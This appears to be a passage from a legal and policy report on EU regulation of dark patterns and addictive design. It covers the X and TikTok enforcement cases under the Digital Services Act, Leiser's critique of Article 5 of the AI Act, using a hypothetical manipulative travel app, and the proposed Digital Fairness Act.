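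The decision is less informative about the darkest patterns. The Commission did look beyond the badge, and counted against X that its ranking algorithm gave more prominence to replies from paying accounts. But it considered public information sufficient to prove the breach. Fabbri suggests that proving the addictive features of TikTok's feed may require investigative tools that the Commission did not need here.

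X had 60 working days to tell the Commission how it would end the breach, according to SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*. A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2025) doubted that changing the checkmark would make X safer or more trustworthy.

### TikTok's feed

The Commission addressed infinite scroll in its preliminary findings against TikTok in February 2026, saying that constantly rewarding users with new videos could push them into "autopilot mode". TikTok called the findings "categorically false" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

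In November 2026 the European Commission turned to the algorithm that selects videos for TikTok's feed. The more a user interacts with one kind of video, the more of it TikTok recommends, and *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* describes the harm this can do when the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image. Officials told reporters that no EU regulator had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender before (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*).

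The Commission wants TikTok to stop basing recommendations on viewing time, to give more weight to what users say they want and to make its controls easier to reach. It judged TikTok's existing "not interested" button ineffective. Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, also reports that TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate". The findings are not final, and TikTok can still contest them before the Commission decides on a fine of up to 6 per cent of annual revenue.

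These findings come closer to the darkest tier than anything in Leiser and Santos's sample. As Isola (2026) explains in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, the Commission based them on Articles 34 and 35 rather than Article 25. Article 34 requires the largest platforms to assess the systemic risks their design creates, and Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks. The exclusion for practices under the UCPD and the GDPR does not apply to either duty, so the Commission can leave the meaning of "covered" unsettled. It has to show that TikTok assessed the risk badly or did too little about it, but does not have to prove that TikTok manipulated anyone into a particular choice.

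Leiser and Santos had anticipated this route, observing that Article 35 allows regulators to seek changes to a service's design and functioning. Its weakness is that the duties apply only to services the Commission has designated as very large, for which the threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU. A smaller app could run an identical feed without owing either duty.

Private groups can also use the DSA to change a recommender system. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights organisation, sued Meta over Article 38, which entitles users of the largest platforms to a feed not based on profiling. Meta had to introduce a new interface for Instagram and Facebook in the Netherlands. According to Fabbri, Meta offered no technical justification for the old interface at the first hearing.

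### Audits, A/B tests and design standards

Leiser and Santos want regulators to bring in computer science expertise and to call dark patterns by that name in their decisions. They knew of only one decision that used the term, by the Italian data protection authority against a company called Ediscom. Using the term takes little effort and makes cases easier to find and compare. Technical expertise matters more, because naming the practice doesn't help regulators uncover hidden patterns.

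*Deceptive Design and Minors*, a report by Leiser that appeared with Dutch parliamentary papers, adds proposals for mandatory algorithmic audits and binding design standards for children. It draws on the EU's Digital Fitness Check, an October 2024 review of consumer law, and treats the form of the Digital Fairness Act as still unknown, so it dates from between that review and the Act's proposal in November 2026.

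Under the audit proposal, platforms would regularly examine their own algorithms for techniques that exploit children's vulnerabilities. The DSA already makes the largest platforms pay for an independent audit every year, so the proposal would mainly add a focus on children and possibly cover smaller services. Self-examination has a weakness, since the company decides what to look for. Leiser also recommends giving regulators the power to audit platforms, along with tools to detect manipulation in the system architecture.

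An outside auditor's hardest task is establishing why a particular user saw a particular design. Companies constantly run A/B tests, in which they show different versions of a page to randomly chosen users and compare the results. Companies that personalise manipulation also show users different versions, but they choose each version according to the user's susceptibility. Leiser and Santos point out that an observer cannot reliably distinguish personalisation from A/B testing, changes over time or chance.

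Suppose the travel site shows a countdown clock to half its visitors. A passenger who sees it can't tell whether the site chose people at random or chose those who tend to panic. An auditor could set up 100 accounts with a browsing history that suggests impulsive buying and 100 without one. If the clock appears on about 50 accounts in each group, the site is probably running a random test. If it appears on 80 of the impulsive accounts and 20 of the others, the site is probably targeting impulsive buyers. But the auditor's accounts are new, and a system that relies on years of real behaviour may not react to them.

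The company can answer the question from its own records. An auditor would need to see who received which version and on what basis, what the system was built to maximise, which data and inferences about each user it used, and how it changed over time. Although A/B tests confuse outsiders, the results of past tests are some of the best evidence available to an auditor because they can show an effect on behaviour. If 9 per cent of randomly chosen visitors bought insurance when the clock was on the page and 4 per cent when it was not, the clock was probably responsible for the difference.

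The Commission can already order a very large platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to explain them. For those platforms, the Commission is more likely to be short of people who can interpret the material than of legal power.

Leiser's design standards would avoid some of these problems of proof. They would put children's welfare ahead of engagement and prohibit countdown timers, in-app purchase prompts and loot boxes (randomised rewards in games). A regulator who found a timer on a child's screen would not have to show that the platform had targeted that child. Such rules are harder to write for a recommender system, which may have no single feature to ban. They would have to limit what the system may optimise, much as the Commission now wants TikTok to stop using viewing time.

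Standards for children also require platforms to know which users are children. The Commission's guidelines on protecting minors provide for age checks using the EU's digital identity wallet. These checks process personal data, including adults' data, so data protection authorities would have a say in how platforms apply a rule meant to protect children from manipulation.

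## The AI Act's place, and the case for a single new law

Article 25 of the DSA is about interfaces. Leiser compares it to a rule that dictates the colour of a homeowner's walls but ignores the foundations. The AI Act regulates AI systems wherever they operate in a service, so Leiser (2024) turned to it in *Psychological Patterns and Article 5 of the AI Act* to address manipulation that the DSA may miss.

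Leiser calls these hidden techniques "psychological patterns" and lists twenty of them. In one, a service slows down as the user is making an important choice, so that the user starts to doubt it. In another, an algorithm adapts to each person's behaviour to make them more dependent on the service. Only some of the twenty need AI. A programmer can add a five-second delay to a cancellation page with a line of ordinary code, and the AI Act would not apply to it. The Act therefore covers less of the system architecture than Leiser's list implies, and is better suited to systems that learn how to influence a particular person.

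There is some evidence that such learning works. Leiser describes an experiment in which Maurits Kaptein and colleagues asked people which kinds of persuasion affected them, then sent them text messages meant to reduce their snacking. Messages that matched a person's profile worked better than the others. But the participants were trying to snack less, so the experiment did not test whether profiling can push people into decisions against their interests.

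### An app that learns who gives in to urgency

Leiser imagines a system that detects when a user is more susceptible to time pressure than to other biases, then bombards them with urgent prompts. Suppose the travel site builds this into an app. The app tries discounts, reviews and countdowns on each customer and detects that one customer buys when hurried. It then shows that customer ten-minute offers late in the evening, when their past behaviour suggests they are least likely to resist.

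Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI systems. Leiser finds six conditions in it, and a regulator would have to establish them all.

| Condition in Article 5(1)(a) | The travel app |
|---|---|
| Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it | Yes, because the app learns from behaviour which prompts to show |
| The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones | Not subliminal, since the customer sees the countdown, but probably manipulative |
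| The aim or effect is to materially distort behaviour | Likely, if company records show that the timing changes what people buy |
| The distortion appreciably impairs the ability to make an informed decision | Arguable: ten minutes leave little time to compare prices, but the terms are on the screen |
| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Hard to prove for one customer |
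| The decision causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | Unlikely for €20 of insurance; possible for a €4,000 holiday on credit that the customer cannot repay |

The fifth condition is difficult to prove even with good data. If 10 in 100 of these customers buy when the app times the offer and 4 in 100 buy when it does not, the timing explains about six of every ten purchases, but nobody can tell which buyers would have bought anyway. Article 5(1)(a) also covers distorting the behaviour of a group, so a regulator might be able to rely on the group figures.

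Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. Leiser's test has four parts: someone markets or uses an AI system; the system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation; this materially distorts behaviour; and it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The regulator does not have to show a manipulative technique. But a weakness for urgency is not a listed vulnerability, so the ban would apply to the app only if it exploited, say, a child's impulsiveness or a customer's poverty. The ban better fits another of Leiser's examples, a system that shows convoluted prices to people with dyscalculia, a difficulty with numbers.

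If neither ban applies, the AI Act does little about the app. Its duties for "high-risk" systems cover listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, but not selling flights. Consumer law may do more. If the ten-minute deadline is false, the UCPD's annex already bans the claim in all circumstances, with no need to prove harm.

### Leiser's criticisms and the adopted text

Leiser objects that the Act leaves its main terms undefined. It is unclear when an influence is "beyond a person's consciousness", and medicine, psychology and law have no shared definition of harm. A regulator would also have to prove that the manipulation caused the harm. Article 5 bans manipulation for economic or political ends only if it causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm.

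The article relied on a leaked draft, but the adopted wording is very close to it. The main change in Article 5(1)(a) is that harm must now be "reasonably likely" rather than "likely". Leiser had suggested in discussing an earlier draft that this phrase might lower the threshold. The phrase could equally direct courts to ask what a company should have foreseen.

More seriously, Leiser is inconsistent about what the ban covers. The six conditions correctly list manipulative or deceptive techniques as an alternative to subliminal ones, but Leiser later writes that a practice must be "both subliminal and causative of harm". That describes the Commission's 2021 proposal, before the European Parliament pressed for the wider wording. The mistake matters because Leiser then warns that advertising based on biometric data could escape the ban if people can perceive it. Under the adopted text, a technique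 that people can perceive may still be manipulative. Recital 29 expressly includes techniques that people notice but cannot control or resist, which fairly describes the travel app's countdown.

The complaint about undefined terms is also only partly right. The concepts of material distortion and appreciable impairment come from the UCPD, which has applied since 2007, and the Commission's February 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices use that Directive to interpret them. Recital 29 refers to sufficiently important effects on physical health, psychological health or financial interests, and includes harm that accumulates over time. Neither the recital nor the guidelines, which are not binding, can specify exactly how much harm is enough. Leiser's concerns about the harm threshold and proof of causation are therefore stronger than the concern about definitions.

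Leiser proposes that courts read Article 5(1)(a) as a ban on techniques that work "at a subconscious level" and could cause physical or psychological harm. This would relax the harm test by no longer requiring the harm to be significant. But it would also exclude manipulative and deceptive techniques, as well as financial harm, from the ban. This reading is closer to the 2021 proposal than to the law the EU adopted, and it would not cover the travel app.

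The proposed reading of Article 5(1)(b) is wider in that it adds suggestibility and cognitive biases to the vulnerabilities, so it would cover a weakness for urgency. However, it applies only to systems "purposefully designed" to exploit people. The travel company could reply that it designed the app to increase sales and that the software found the hurried customers by itself. The adopted text already deals with that defence, because it covers systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that was not their aim.

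Courts could hardly adopt either reading, since they cannot delete the word "significant" or add to a closed list of vulnerabilities. The proposals make more sense as amendments. One would define an informed decision as requiring a complete understanding of the relevant information, outcomes and alternatives. Almost nobody has that understanding when booking a flight, so the definition would not separate manipulation from ordinary shopping. Leiser is more persuasive in asking for rules on systems that change people's preferences over time. Article 5(1)(a) depends on a decision the person would not otherwise have taken, but if someone's preferences have slowly changed, their decision may not look out of character.

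### The AI Act and children

In the later report on deceptive design and minors, Leiser concludes that the thresholds in Article 5 "might be too high" for subtle, personalised manipulation of children, and expects the bans to cover only extreme cases. Children are among the people Article 5(1)(b) most clearly protects, because it lists age as a vulnerability. If the thresholds are too high to protect children, they are even harder to meet when the target is an adult.

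Leiser's examples include autoplay and "streaks", which reward a child for coming back every day. One more day of use does little damage, but months of it may affect attention or sleep. To prove this, a regulator would have to separate the effect of one app from everything else in the child's life. Leiser wants the law to count cumulative harm, but recital 29 already does, so the main difficulty is proving it. The recommendation that authorities recruit AI specialists, psychologists and behavioural scientists addresses that difficulty more directly than changing the law would.

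The report's account of Article 5 is more accurate than the 2024 article's. Leiser now accepts that economic harm can count and that exploitation can be incidental. Leiser also warns about "large action models", AI systems that predict what users want and act on the prediction. Such a system could keep adjusting its prompts, making it harder to establish which prompt influenced a child.

### How Article 5 fits with the other laws

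Unlike the DSA, the AI Act does not exclude practices covered by the UCPD or the GDPR. Recital 29 describes the Act's bans as complementary to the UCPD. In its guidelines, the Commission treats dark patterns as an example of manipulative techniques under Article 5 when they are likely to cause significant harm.

The travel app shows how the laws could work together. Consumer law could deal with a false deadline or a €20 loss, and the GDPR with the profiling. Article 5 would apply only to serious harm, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. Its high threshold is less of a defect when other laws cover less serious harm. Leiser's criticism is strongest where consumer law does not apply, for instance when a campaign uses AI to manipulate voters.

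The AI Act's relationship with the GDPR is less clear, because the Act applies "without prejudice" to it. Wünschelbaum, in *Without Prejudice to What?*, explains that a later and more specific law would ordinarily prevail, and that the clause rules this out but leaves unclear how both laws apply to the same processing. Wünschelbaum proposes using the GDPR's open terms, since whether a company's interest is "legitimate" depends partly on other legal standards. On this reading, a company could hardly claim a legitimate interest in profiling customers for a system that Article 5 bans.

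### The argument for one comprehensive law

Each existing law applies only to certain things, such as personal data, consumer transactions, online platforms or AI systems, so a company can escape one of them without changing what it does to people. The travel company could replace its AI with a fixed rule that sends a countdown to anyone who has previously bought within ten minutes of seeing an offer. The customer would notice no difference, but the AI Act would no longer apply. The best reason for a single law is that it could apply based on the effect on the user, whatever the technology or type of business.

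Another argument is economic. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026) write that manipulative and addictive designs follow predictably from business models that depend on engagement, helped by companies' advantages over users in power and information. If the designs have a common cause, separate bans on each form may keep missing new ones. Albert and colleagues find the DSA's scope and enforcement insufficient, and want an ambitious Digital Fairness Act to cover the full range of unfair digital commercial practices. Mozilla's *Pathways to a Fairer Digital World* (2025) argued for a regulation instead of a directive, and for centralised enforcement.

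These arguments, however, support a stronger consumer law. A law about all manipulative design would also need rules for employers, public authorities and political campaigns, where different kinds of pressure are acceptable. For example, an urgent message about a real tax deadline helps the person who receives it. Legislators would probably write separate chapters for these settings and still face many of the present questions about overlap, but within one statute.

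### The argument from business for fewer rules

Technology companies also complain about overlapping laws, but most want the EU to add fewer new ones. CCIA Europe (2025), a trade association, asked the Commission to clarify existing rules instead of duplicating them. In a joint industry letter, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) objected that the Digital Fairness Act relies heavily on the 2024 review of consumer law, which came before the DSA, the Digital Markets Act and the AI Act were fully in force. DIGITALEUROPE is right about the timing, because the review covered 2017 to 2023 and the Commission did not fine a platform under the DSA until December 2025.

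After the Commission published its proposal, the association warned of an "enforcement maze" in which data protection, consumer and market surveillance authorities oversee similar practices. CCIA's *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules Despite Commission’s Recent Pledge* (2026) raises two narrower objections. A ban on repeatedly asking users to reconsider a choice could cover reminders to turn on multi-factor authentication, which protects users' accounts. Requiring companies to foresee that a customer is in financial distress or has an addiction may also force them to collect sensitive data, contrary to the GDPR's principle of data minimisation.

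The first objection justifies adding an exemption, but not abandoning the law. The second is harder to answer. The proposed rules on personalised advertising and pricing state that traders need not process extra data to find out who is vulnerable, but the proposal's wider definition of vulnerability also applies outside those rules.

Enforcing existing law first, as the industry advises, would not extend Article 25 of the DSA to a shop's own website. The advice is more persuasive against proposals that repeat a duty the same company already has.

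### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The Commission proposed the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. As of December, the European Parliament and the Council still have to negotiate and adopt it. It would apply 12 months after entering into force, which EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) describes as short for a law that requires businesses to redesign interfaces across the internet.

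The European Commission's proposed *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) would replace one of the four laws in Leiser's mix, the UCPD, with a regulation that keeps its substance, and would leave the other three in place. The move to a regulation would replace 27 national versions and is a legal precondition for the Commission to enforce consumer law itself. A new chapter would add nearly twenty obligations on matters such as dark patterns, influencer marketing and addictive design.

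In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), who include Leiser's co-author Cristiana Santos, call its title a misnomer because the Act would also govern offline trade. They suggest "Unfair Commercial Practices Regulation" instead. They welcome the Commission's power to update the blacklist of digital practices without a new law, but want that power to cover the whole blacklist. They also welcome the Act's recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances as well as from age or disability.

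Article 10 bans interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. It takes much of its wording from Article 25 of the DSA but applies to every trader, including shops that have their own websites. As a result, Article 25 may apply to few cases. The DSA excludes practices covered by the UCPD, and the Commission wants references to the UCPD in other laws to be read as references to the new Act. The new Act would both govern and forbid manipulative interfaces that businesses show to consumers, so Article 25 would exclude them however courts interpret "covered". Article 25 would mainly protect business users and people making non-commercial decisions. Legislators could avoid this by amending the exclusion.

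For the travel app, the Act would have a clear advantage over the AI Act, because Article 10 does not require significant harm. *EU unveils plan to ban dark patterns and addictive digital designs* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that the ban on dark patterns includes false claims that a product is almost sold out. A genuine ten-minute offer aimed at someone who cannot resist it is a harder case. The option preferred in the Commission's impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog points out that the proposed article on advertising omits this ban. It covers only profiling minors and using sensitive data. A regulator would probably have to rely on the general words of Article 10, which again refer to interfaces, and argue that they extend to the system that chooses when to make the offer.

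In the report on minors, which predates the proposal, Leiser called for a more comprehensive framework through the Act but designed the recommendations to work either as amendments to existing laws or as a new regulation. One recommendation was to ban "personalised urgency cues" that exploit cognitive biases, particularly in children. This ban would cover the travel app much more directly than Article 10 does. Leiser also noted that the law does not always treat children as consumers in the digital spaces they use. The proposal does not solve that problem because it covers only commercial practices between businesses and consumers. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, thanked Leiser for feedback on its position paper about the Act, but this does not imply Leiser's endorsement.

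In *EU's plan to tackle manipulative digital practices will benefit consumers*, the European Consumer Organisation (BEUC) supports the proposal for its clearer guardrails. The researchers quoted by the Science Media Center in Germany see it as an important adaptation to changing digital markets. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Digitalregeln*, think it could combine consumer protection, competition and legal certainty, as long as authorities enforce it consistently.
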